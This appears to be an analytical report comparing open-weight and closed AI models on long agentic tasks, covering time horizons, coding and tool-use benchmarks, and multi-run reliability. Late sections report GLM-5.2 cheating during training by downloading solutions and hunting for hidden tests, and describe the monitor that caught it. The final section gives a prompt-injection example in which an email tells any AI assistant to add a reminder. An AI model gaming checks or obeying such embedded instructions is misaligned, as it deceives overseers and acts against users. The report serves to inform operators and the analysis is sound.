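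| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | About 58 min | About 15 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | Feb 2025 | 54 min (28–89) | 15 min |
| o3 (closed) | Apr 2025 | 92 min (46–169) | 20 min |

METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the best models of late 2024. Kimi K2 Thinking roughly matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier. METR added OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to its log in August 2025, but the entry has no figure.

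The DeepSeek and Qwen results may be a little low. METR spent only about one working day per model finding a good set-up, less than for some earlier models, and it reached all six through OpenRouter. The tests of Kimi K2 on different hosts showed that a faulty server can ruin a model's tool calls. METR tries to find a host that runs an open model correctly, but it can only use those that promise not to keep its private tasks.

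The ranges are so wide that the differences between the four DeepSeek models mean little. R1 and V3 have almost the same 80 per cent horizon, even though only R1 reasons at length. K2 Thinking, the first of these models with heavy training in tool use, has an 80 per cent horizon more than three times as long as R1's. For someone who wants to leave an agent to work unsupervised, the 80 per cent horizon matters more than the 50 per cent one.

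The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI, especially in the range where most of these models fall. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold rise, to 5 hours, takes a much larger improvement. So the rise from Qwen2.5 to R1 was probably less impressive than it looks, and the rise from R1 to K2 Thinking was probably more impressive than it looks.

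*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how errors in the human times affect the results. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed, but a consistent error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. K2 Thinking's 58 minutes could then be anything from 25 minutes to more than two hours. Such an error would move every model's horizon together, so it matters less for comparing models than for deciding which jobs to give one.

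### Extending the trend into 2026

As of August 2026, the last open-weight model added to METR's log was Kimi K2 Thinking, so the log included none of the million-token models, which all came later. Mozilla nevertheless used METR's data in September to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months.

Mozilla's estimate assumes that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Over the 4.4 months by which open models lag, it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), so closed models should be able to finish tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can at the same date. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. By this estimate, an open model released that month should have had a horizon of about seven hours, and open models should have reached 12 hours by that summer.

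These figures are hard to reconcile with K2 Thinking's one-hour horizon in November 2025. Mozilla estimates that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months. At that rate, open models would go from K2 Thinking's one hour to 12 hours in January 2027, eleven months after Opus 4.6. Either open models improved much faster than that after K2 Thinking, or their lag on long tasks is well over 4.4 months.

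The fit also can't hold for long. If open models kept doubling their horizon every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5, open models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. Newer figures for closed models make that overtaking less likely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

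METR had to add much longer tasks to measure this because its earlier set was unreliable above 16 hours. It also added tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. So even for the best closed models, a week-long horizon applies to work that a program can check.

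### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests open-weight models on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Overall, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, in December 2025.

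CAISI calculates this overall level from results for 35 models on 15 benchmarks. It gives every model an ability and every task a difficulty, and the difference between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving any task, so if the weaker one solves half of a set of tasks, the stronger one should solve about 91 per cent.

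Two of the benchmarks test software work. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of real bug reports and requests from well-known projects, such as the web framework Django. PortBench is CAISI's own private benchmark. The agent has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and CAISI then runs hidden tests on the new version.

| Model | PortBench (private) | SWE-bench Verified (public) |
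|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.8 | 73.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 60.7 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 80.1 | 89.6 |

GLM-5.2 is 14 points behind Mythos Preview on the public test, SWE-bench, and 38 points behind on the private one, PortBench. Scores bunch together near the top of an easy test, so converting them to odds gives a fairer comparison. Mythos Preview has 2.8 times GLM-5.2's odds of success on SWE-bench and 5.6 times on PortBench. GPT-5.5 has 1.4 and 5.0 times GLM-5.2's odds, and Opus 4.8 has 2.2 times on both tests. GLM-5.2 therefore looks better on the public test than on the private one only when compared with some closed models. Opus 4.8 shows the same pattern against those models, so the pattern doesn't establish that Zhipu trained GLM-5.2 for the public test.

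Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found the model significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

CAISI's set-up also affects the results. It ran every model in the same simple harness, with a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens for SWE-bench and a million for PortBench. Output counts in full, new input counts for 23 per cent, and all input, including repeats, counts for another 2 per cent. An agent that starts with a 10,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens at each call, half of them its own output, would reach the SWE-bench limit after about 120 calls and the PortBench limit after about 185. A model that needs many small steps might have finished with a higher limit, and tests of this length don't measure how models perform after thousands of calls.

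CAISI says its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other people's for such reasons. For example, it measured 73.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Kimchi lists 80.6.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from about one month to ten:

| Measure | Open model or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Kimi K2 Thinking, Nov 2025 | 8 months |
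| CAISI's overall level | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Apr 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI's overall level | GLM-5.2, Jun 2026 | 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| AI World index | Autumn 2026 | 2–5 months |

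The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Hugging Face used the AI World index in its autumn report, according to 凤凰网.

The rows for private and public benchmarks cover 17 tests. The lag on each test is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model passing it. The lag was nearly twice as long on private tests, whose questions developers couldn't see. Developers may have trained on the public questions, or on enough similar ones to have much the same effect. Faulty hosting could also explain part of the difference, because people who run private tests often have to use outside hosts to keep their questions secret.

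The two rows for Kimi K3 come from scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and show how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of tests. Agent work and short coding problems, the skills Moonshot trained most, make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. The index from the research group Epoch AI covers a wider range of subjects and adjusts for the difficulty of each test. K3 did poorly on Epoch's hard mathematics problems, which do not count towards the Artificial Analysis result. For someone who wants an agent to write code, the shorter lag on the Artificial Analysis index may be more relevant. Mozilla gives Epoch's average lag as about four months.

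Results also depend on reasoning effort, which many models let the user set. Higher effort usually gives better answers but costs more. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, points out that Moonshot ran all of its K3 benchmarks at maximum effort, often using many more tokens than the closed models did. *DeepSWE 1.1*, LLM Reference's collection of coding scores, lists a closed Anthropic model that rose from 57.7 at low effort to 68.8 at maximum. That gain is as large as many of the differences between open and closed models, so a K3 agent run at lower effort may perform noticeably worse than its published scores suggest. Thezvi estimates that K3 was at least four months behind closed models, and probably six, and attributes some of its progress to distillation from them.

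All these estimates compare an open model with closed models that had already come out. Nobody can measure how long open models will take to match today's best closed model until they do. In July, Scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about eleven months after its release, which is more than twice K3's lag behind earlier closed models on the same index.

More recent scores suggest a smaller gap, at least on some tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5's 58. But METR credits GPT-6 Astra, among other models, with week-long tasks, and the index doesn't measure whether K3.1 Pro could do those.

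The lag between open and closed models can be used to estimate roughly what horizon the best open models might have now. Suppose closed models have a horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months. An open model five months behind would then have a horizon of about 15 hours, and one ten months behind about six. If the open model's 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of that, as K2 Thinking's was, it would finish four out of five tasks that take a person about four hours if it is five months behind, or about one and a half hours if it is ten months behind. These figures assume that open and closed models follow the same trend, and they apply to models the size of K3, not to ones that fit on a graphics card.

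### DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench

DeepSWE is probably the best public test of whether an open model can finish a substantial programming job without help. The company Datacurve wrote 113 new tasks for 91 active open-source projects. Epoch AI explains that none of the solutions went into the real projects, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Agents work in a sandbox with no internet access, and a program written for each task checks what the finished software does. Every model on the public leaderboard runs in the same harness and attempts each task four times. Running out of context or time counts as a failure.

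When the test came out in May 2026, *DeepSWE* listed GPT-5.5 at 70 per cent and the open models far lower, with Kimi K2.6 at 24, GLM-5.1 at 18 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 8. Yet Kimchi lists both K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at about 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. These two models could evidently fix the kind of bug that developers had been training models on for years, but usually failed at larger jobs. Tasks on DeepSWE need more than five times as much code as those on SWE-bench Pro, which is itself a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified.

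That changed within about three months. These are scores on the revised version, DeepSWE 1.1:

| Model | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5 | Moonshot, in Claude Code |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 74.1 | Datacurve |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | Datacurve |
| GLM-5.3 | 66.9 | Zhipu |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 58.7 | Alibaba |

Hugging Face's autumn report gives GLM-5.3 a score of 69 per cent, slightly higher than the one Zhipu reported, according to 凤凰网. In the same comparison, K3 also scored 69 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 70. GLM-5.3 cost an average of $3.99 per task and Fable 5 cost $13.41, or about $5.80 and $19 per finished task. K3.1 Pro's 75.5 isn't directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's score because Moonshot used a different harness, but an open model was clearly no longer far behind.

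Scores on DeepSWE rose from 24 per cent for K2.6 in April to 68.5 per cent for K3 in July, a larger jump than a trend measured in months would predict. K3 is nearly three times the size of K2.6, which probably explains part of it. Developers could also have started training on similar tasks once DeepSWE became popular, without using the test itself. Even so, a model that finishes two-thirds of such jobs at the first try is useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's models so profitable.

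The evidence for models that fit on one graphics card is thinner. Qwen3.8-Flash is too big for such a card, and only Alibaba's own tests put the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B ahead of it at software engineering. In *LLM Benchmarks*, akitaonrails (2026) tested models independently in August. K3 scored 95 out of 100 and GLM-5.3 scored 94, close to Fable 5's 96, while a 27-billion-parameter Qwen running locally scored 51. This is only one developer's test and it predates Qwen4, but it suggests that the large open models had nearly caught up with closed ones at ordinary programming while a typical self-hosted model was still far behind.

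Terminal-Bench tests work on the command line, such as configuring servers and processing data. Scores depend heavily on the version. On version 2.1, K3 scored 88.3, nearly matching the 88.8 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mozilla. GLM-5.3 scored 88.2. But on version 3.0, GLM-5.3 scored only 28.3, according to Zhipu's own figures, reported by Build Fast with AI (2026). Scores near 90 mostly showed that version 2.1 had become too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

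Moonshot AI reports scores on version 4.0 of 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro, 66.4 for Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. But open models do much worse on a version for scientific work. 凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13 per cent on it and GPT-6 Astra 63, and that most open models scored below 10. Open models are closest to closed ones in programming, so an operator can't assume an agent will compare as well in another field.

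### Runs of eight hours and more

Developers also describe single runs that lasted much longer than any of these tests. Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.1 can run for up to eight hours. Developments Today's *Kimi K2.6 enters the frontier race with an open-weight pitch* repeats Moonshot's claim that K2.6 can run for more than 12 hours and make over 4,000 tool calls, or about one every 11 seconds.

In a run that Moonshot describes in more detail, K3.1 Pro started from an open-source model of the human body, with hundreds of bones and muscles, and had to build a simulator and teach the simulated body to walk. At first the body fell over within seconds. After 167 missions and 420 reviews, it could walk for 11.2 seconds. When K3.1 Pro couldn't get the arms to move properly by adjusting the reward, it stopped and ran experiments on how the simulator behaved.

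This is real progress since AutoGPT and the other agents of 2023. To make thousands of useful tool calls, an agent must format them correctly, keep going after errors and keep track of what it has done after its context fills up. One genuine run is enough to show that a model can do this.

A published run in which a model finishes a long project doesn't show how often the model succeeds, because developers choose which runs to publish and rarely mention how many others failed. If a model succeeds at 5 per cent of such projects, a developer who tries 20 of them has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one success to write about, while someone with a single project has a 5 per cent chance.

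The number of hours is also a poor guide to difficulty. The same work takes twice as long on a server that generates tokens half as fast. Making a simulated body walk is a long task in METR's sense, since each attempt builds on the results of earlier ones, but it suits an agent unusually well. The agent can measure how many seconds the body stays upright, try something else, and keep whatever works. Few jobs give such clear feedback, and in jobs that don't, a mistake may go unnoticed for hours.

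Averages over many long tasks are better evidence. On Moonshot's benchmark of long programming jobs, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 per cent and K3 scored 55.95. The extra reinforcement learning therefore added about five points, whereas Moonshot's model gained more than 50 on one test of command-line work. Moonshot writes and runs the programming benchmark, but it has no obvious reason to make the improvement look small.

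FrontierSWE, an outside test, uses projects that last from hours to tens of hours, according to LLM Stats' *FrontierSWE*. Mozilla reports that K3 scored 81.2 on it and Fable 5 scored 86.6. These are dominance scores, which rank agents against one another rather than measure the percentage of projects each agent finished.

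## Reliability across many steps and many runs

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, every step has to be right, and an agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Over 300 steps, the chance falls to 5 per cent. An agent can therefore do well on short tasks and still fail most long ones.

If the same agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.999^100, or about 90 per cent. Error recovery matters as much as raw accuracy, because an agent that never repaired anything would have to make a tenth as many errors to do as well.

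Moonshot advertises runs of 4,000 tool calls for Kimi K2.6. If a single unrepaired error made a run fail, an agent that averaged one such error per 1,000 calls would finish only 2 per cent of runs that long. To finish half of them, it could average no more than about one such error per 5,800 calls.

### Errors that an agent can notice

An agent can repair an error only if something reveals it, and in programming, tests often do. Latitude, a company whose software traces agents' runs, gave several models a bug that made a piece of code run twice instead of once. With a test suite to run, every model fixed it. Latitude then gave each model 13 attempts with only the bug report and the source code, and no way to run anything. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 13 times and Kimi K3 12 times, but Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only three times. The models that failed mostly understood the bug, but rewrote far more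 of the program than necessary and broke something else. The tests made a very large difference to Opus 4.8, though a result from one bug is weak evidence of which model is best.

Without a good signal, an agent can do most of a job and still fail. On the 30 Android app-building tasks in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, K3 solved 12 per cent (uncertainty range 3 to 22 per cent), although its runs got 72.8 per cent of the way to a complete solution on average. GPT-6 Astra solved 28 per cent and got 82.2 per cent of the way on average. Compounding failures could account for much of this gap. If a task had seven independent requirements and an agent met each one 73 per cent of the time, it would meet all seven only 11 per cent of the time.

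K3 can also be very dependable at programming. In a test by the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026), it succeeded in 57 of 63 runs (90 per cent), one fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 79 per cent. An operator can't assume that a model's success rate on one kind of programming will hold for another, let alone for other work.

The arithmetic also wrongly assumes that every step is equally risky. If DeepSeek-R1, with its 27-minute horizon, had a constant risk of failure, it would finish about 5 per cent of two-hour tasks and almost no eight-hour ones. METR's curve gives 24 and 10 per cent for the same tasks. A likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary widely, and an agent can complete some of them but has no chance at others.

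### At least once or every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds (pass@8) is 1 − 0.2^8, or 99.9997 per cent. The chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.8^8, or about 17 per cent.

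Pass@k is a suitable measure for a programmer who runs eight attempts at a bug and keeps one that passes the tests. Pass^k is better for an agent that processes refunds every night with nobody checking, because every run has to be correct.

Small models' success rates fall sharply when they have to succeed on every attempt. Before training, the small Qwen model that Wang and colleagues trained for a retail help desk succeeded on 66.4 per cent of single attempts, but its chance of succeeding three times out of three was only 43.2 per cent. Training raised the second figure to 51.2 per cent, so the agent would still mishandle about half of these requests at least once in three tries.

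Closed models are also unreliable across repeated runs. CAR-bench ranks agents by how often they succeed in all three attempts at a task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58 per cent, and Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, scored 31 per cent. When the agent had to clarify the request first, they scored 46 and 22 per cent respectively.

Many jobs need a much higher success rate than any of these. METR does not report the length of task that agents finish 99 per cent of the time. It explains that measuring this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. Kimi K2 Thinking had a 50 per cent horizon of about an hour, and extending its curve gives a 99 per cent horizon of under a minute. This estimate is rough because the curve was fitted mostly to longer tasks, but an hour is certainly the wrong figure to use for an agent that must not fail.

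An operator can measure reliability directly on a particular job if the job is cheap to repeat. An agent that fails on average once in 100 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. So 300 successes in a row are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, as long as the test cases resemble the real ones. On a rented RTX 5090, at 22 cents a task, 300 runs would take about four days and cost about $66.

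### Running a cheap model twice

Open models are often much cheaper than closed ones, so a user might run one twice instead of paying for a better model. METR's curve suggests that K2 Thinking would finish about 29 per cent of tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, the length at which GPT-5 finishes half. If two attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.71², or about 50 per cent, the same as for one attempt by GPT-5.

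Attempts at the same task are not independent, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again. GPT-5's results varied on only about a third of METR's tasks of roughly this length. It always passed half of the rest and always failed the other half. If it passes the varying third half of the time, one attempt succeeds at 50 per cent of all the tasks. At least one of two attempts succeeds at 58 per cent, rather than the 75 per cent expected if attempts were independent. Unlimited attempts would reach only 67 per cent.

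Open models follow a similar pattern on Toolathlon, a test of office and technical work. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, designed it around long jobs that involve several applications, such as managing email with the help of a calendar and a file system. The leaderboard for *The Tool Decathlon* in March 2026 gave these percentages:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of three | All three |
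|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 48.8 | 62.0 | 34.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 40.7 | 51.9 | 27.8 |
| GLM-5 | 39.2 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.2 | 54.6 | 16.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.8 | 38.9 | 14.8 |

Across the 108 tasks, it can be inferred that GLM-5 succeeded three times at 28, twice at 15, once at 13 and never at 52. Based on these counts, GLM-5 would succeed at least once in two attempts on about 48 per cent of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the figure would have been 63 per cent.

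Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.2 per cent with a single attempt, although in a different harness. Running GLM-5 twice would therefore have matched it if someone could always tell which attempt had succeeded. Toolathlon has a grading script for every task, but operators usually don't have one for theirs. Choosing between the two attempts at random would bring GLM-5 back to 39 per cent.

Making several attempts therefore works best for programming, where tests can pick out the good one. On DeepSWE, three attempts with GLM-5.3 cost less than one with Claude Fable 5. Repeated attempts work badly for jobs that change something outside the computer, such as refunding a customer, because a second attempt doesn't take back a wrong refund sent by the first.

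Which open model looks best also depends on how repeated attempts are scored. DeepSeek-V3.2 beats GLM-5 on pass@3, which requires only one success in three attempts, but GLM-5 is much more likely to succeed all three times. Someone using pass@3 to choose between them for unattended work would pick the less consistent model.

An agent's chance of success varies from task to task, which helps an operator who knows which jobs it can do. GLM-5 succeeded in all three attempts on 26 per cent of tasks. With the same 39 per cent chance on every task, it would have done so on only 6 per cent.

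### What small models can do reliably

Most self-hosted agents run on models small enough for one machine. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 such open-weight models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, on 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty, with GPT-5 for comparison. All the tasks use a small invented database and the same eight simple tools, such as one that looks up a record and one that submits a decision. There are no websites to change or servers to fail, so nearly all failures come from the model. The study scored 16,542 runs.

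The best open model overall was Gemma 4 26B, from Google. It passed 60.0 per cent of its runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6 per cent on the same tasks:

| Kind of task | Steps allowed | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| One tool call | 2 | 100% | 98% |
| Two calls, the second using the first one's result | 4 | 73% | 82% |
| Choosing what to do next from a result | 6 | 53% | 51% |
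| Combining sources that conflict | 8 | 40% | 42% |
| Long planning under lasting constraints | 10 | 0% | 10% |

The two models were equally good at single tool calls. With 45 paired runs at each of the next three levels, the differences are too small to show which model is better. Both were bad at long planning. The 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3, the best open model at that level, scored 16 per cent, and gpt-oss-20b scored 1 per cent.

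Long planning seems to require a separate skill, keeping several constraints in force while working towards a goal, which models of this size mostly lacked in May 2026. Accumulated small errors can't explain the results. Gemma passed 96 per cent of single-call tasks across its full set of runs, so if a ten-step task were just ten of those, it would pass about 66 per cent of the time, not zero. Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B came out later and may be better at handling constraints. GPT-5 was also nine months old by May 2026, so its score is not a guide to the best closed models either.

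Size predicted reliability poorly. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 passed 24 per cent of the single-call tasks, while the 8-billion-parameter version passed 84 per cent. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, passed 93 per cent of the single-call tasks but only 16 per cent of the two-call ones. Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that Mistral Small's tool-call template did not suit the server.

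For simple work, though, a small model is a strong choice because it is cheaper and faster. On a Mac, Gemma cost about a fifth of a cent per passed task and took 16 seconds, compared with 3.3 cents and 41 seconds for GPT-5. An operator could use a small model for lookups and form-filling and keep a larger one for planning. Each level has only five tasks, so the exact percentages would probably change with a different set.

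### Office tools, customer service and a vending machine

The largest open models now do about as well as closed ones on most tests of tool use. The table gives their scores on four such tests, with the best closed-model score from the same source where there is one.

| Test | What the agent does | Open models | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon Verified | Office and technical jobs across several applications | Kimi K3 76.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 74.1, GLM-5.3 73.0 | Claude Opus 4.8, 76.2 |
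| MCP-Atlas | Finds, chooses and calls tools on MCP servers | Kimi K3 84.2, GLM-5.2 82.6 | Claude Fable 5, 84.7 |
| τ²-bench | Serves simulated customers under a company's rules | GLM-5 89.7 | – |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated vending machine for a year | GLM-5.2 $8,314, GLM-5.3 $8,164 | GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 |

The Toolathlon benchmark has 604 tools in 32 applications, from Google Calendar to the database service BigQuery, and a typical task takes about 20 turns. In 2025 the best open-weight model that Li and colleagues tested, an experimental DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 20.1 per cent. On a revised version of the benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 59.9 per cent and GLM-5.3 scored 73.0 per cent two months later. The revision makes the comparison with 2025 rough, but it can't explain all of such a large rise. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base, according to Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3, so the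 whole gain between them came from post-training.

The ranking at the top of Toolathlon is unreliable because published scores for the same model vary. Zhipu reports 76.5 for K3 and 74.7 for Fable 5, while Moonshot AI reports 73.2 for K3 and 77.9 for Fable 5, which reverses their order. Each model's two scores differ by about three points, more than most of the differences between models. An agent that scores 75 also fails a quarter of the time on a single attempt.

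MCP-Atlas now barely distinguishes between good models. The six that Moonshot compared all scored between 82.6 and 84.7 per cent on the benchmark's 500 public tasks. In February, GLM-5 scored 67.8, according to *GLM-5 Leads Open-Source in Coding, Reasoning, Agents*, which also reports that it scored 89.7 on τ²-bench. Neither Moonshot's table for K3 nor Zhipu's for GLM-5.3 includes τ²-bench, so GLM-5's score is a minimum, and probably a low one, for what open models can now do on that benchmark.

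Franzen reports more recent scores from a version of AutomationBench run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The benchmark tests workflows across business applications. K3.1 Pro scored 73 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70, while K3 had earlier scored 58.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether an agent can keep acting sensibly while running a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The agent starts with $500 and must find suppliers, negotiate by email, order stock, set prices and pay $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens of output, many times more than any model's context window. The agent goes out of business if it can't pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

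In September 2026, GLM-5.2 was sixth on the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and GLM-5.3 seventh, each averaged over five runs. Both did better than Claude Opus 4.6 but made little more than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3's large gains in coding evidently did not help it run a shop. Andon Labs notes that the best models use tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding low prices, by haggling or changing suppliers. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. GLM-5.2 earned roughly 13 per cent of that.

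AutoGPT could not keep track of which subtasks it had already tried, but an open model can now run a simulated business for a year and make a profit. Poor judgement, such as failing to recognise a bad price, is now a bigger obstacle than losing coherence over a run of that length.

### How runs go wrong

Two agents with the same score may fail for entirely different reasons. Karmakar and Chatterjee sorted the runs on their long planning tasks by how they ended:

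| How the run ended | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 10% | 0% |
| Stopped early, after at least two successful tool calls | 39% | 23% |
| Made a plan but at most one tool call | 24% | 0% |
| Finished part of the task | 18% | 0% |
| Ran out of steps | 8% | 41% |
| Called a tool that doesn't exist | 0% | 36% |

GPT-5 mostly gave up, while Gemma mostly ran out of steps or invented tools. Doubling GPT-5's step limit helped on only one task, where its successes rose from one in nine to four in nine. On the other tasks, it had rarely reached the original limit.

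**Calls to invented tools** are the easiest of these failures to prevent. A server can restrict the model to the names of the tools currently available, as Moonshot's own service does. This prevents the invalid call, but the model may call an unsuitable tool instead.

**Loops**, which ruined many AutoGPT runs, are less common now but still occur. Wang and colleagues warn that further reinforcement learning can make a model keep repeating the same tool call. When they trained a Qwen model that had already learned from successful attempts on a broad set of tasks, its success rate on the retail help desk fell from 74.3 to 68.1 per cent. Training it on tasks aimed at its remaining mistakes raised the rate to 78.1 per cent. In both cases they deducted 0.15 from the reward for each consecutive identical call. A harness can also detect and interrupt repeated calls, which saves money but doesn't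 finish the task.

**Lost constraints** are harder to fix. In the same experiments, the model usually chose the right tool. Its more common errors were choosing the wrong version of a product, changing the wrong order, or making a change without asking the customer to confirm it. A harness can enforce a rule that a programmer can write down, such as blocking refunds until the customer confirms, but it can't easily detect that the agent picked the blue shirt when the customer wanted the navy one.

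Some models also make decisions for the user when their instructions leave gaps. Moonshot warns that K3 may do this in unexpected ways when it meets a small problem or an unclear request, and attributes the behavior to training on long, difficult tasks. The company recommends setting explicit limits in the prompt. The behavior is awkward for unattended work, because continuing without asking is also what makes such an agent useful.

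**Decline at long context** has become less severe in the best open models. GLM-5 searched the web noticeably better when its harness removed old tool results. K3 benefits little from such context management, scoring 91.2 per cent on BrowseComp when the harness compressed its history at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when it kept everything in a million-token window. These results cover only search, though, and Zhipu says that keeping a million-token window reliable in real engineering is much harder than advertising one. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that GLM-5.2, which has such a window, came within a point of Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE but got only half of Opus's score on SWE-Marathon, which tests even longer jobs such as building a compiler. By October, K3.1 Pro scored 51.7 on SWE-Marathon to Opus 5.5's 46.3 in Moonshot's own comparison.

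**Unfinished work that looks finished** is the most dangerous failure when nobody is watching. On one of the long planning tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Ministral made all the right tool calls, then wrote out its answer and stopped without submitting it. A person reading the answer would think the job was done. The model failed all five runs of that task, but succeeded in all five after a sentence was added to the prompt saying it must submit its decision. The same sentence didn't help four other models, including GPT-5 and Gemma, all of which had gone wrong earlier in the task.

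When Karmakar and Chatterjee told four models to plan first, then act, then submit, all four did worse overall. Ministral's success rate fell by 33 percentage points because it often wrote a careful plan and then ended the run without acting. Operators therefore have to test prompt changes on the model that will do the work.

A more dependable remedy is for the harness to check the result before ending a run, but a model can learn to pass the check without doing the work. During training, GLM-5.2 downloaded finished solutions from GitHub and searched the file system for hidden tests, and Zhipu found that it did this more than its predecessor. The company added a filter to flag suspicious commands and a second model to judge their purpose. When the two caught an attempt to cheat, the system blocked only that command and let the run continue.

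For its main security test of GLM-5.3 in August, Zhipu still deleted the project's version history and limited internet access to a few essential sites so that the agent could not look up the answer. An operator who relies on automatic tests to catch unfinished work should take similar precautions, or at least keep the tests where the agent can't read or change them.

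## Whether an unattended agent keeps to its instructions

An agent can make every tool call correctly and still do something its operator did not want. A third party may have put an instruction in something the agent read, or the agent may have found an easier way to reach its goal than the one its operator intended. These failures can look like competent work, unlike the unprovoked errors described in the previous section.

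### An instruction in the inbox

Suppose someone asks an agent to go through the morning's email and add any meetings to the calendar. In the last line of one email, a newsletter, a baking club asks any AI assistant to add a reminder to buy lemons at three o'clock. The harness fetches the emails and adds their text to the prompt, so the model receives the user's request and the club's request in one stretch of text. It may act on both, adding the meetings and a reminder the user didn't ask for.

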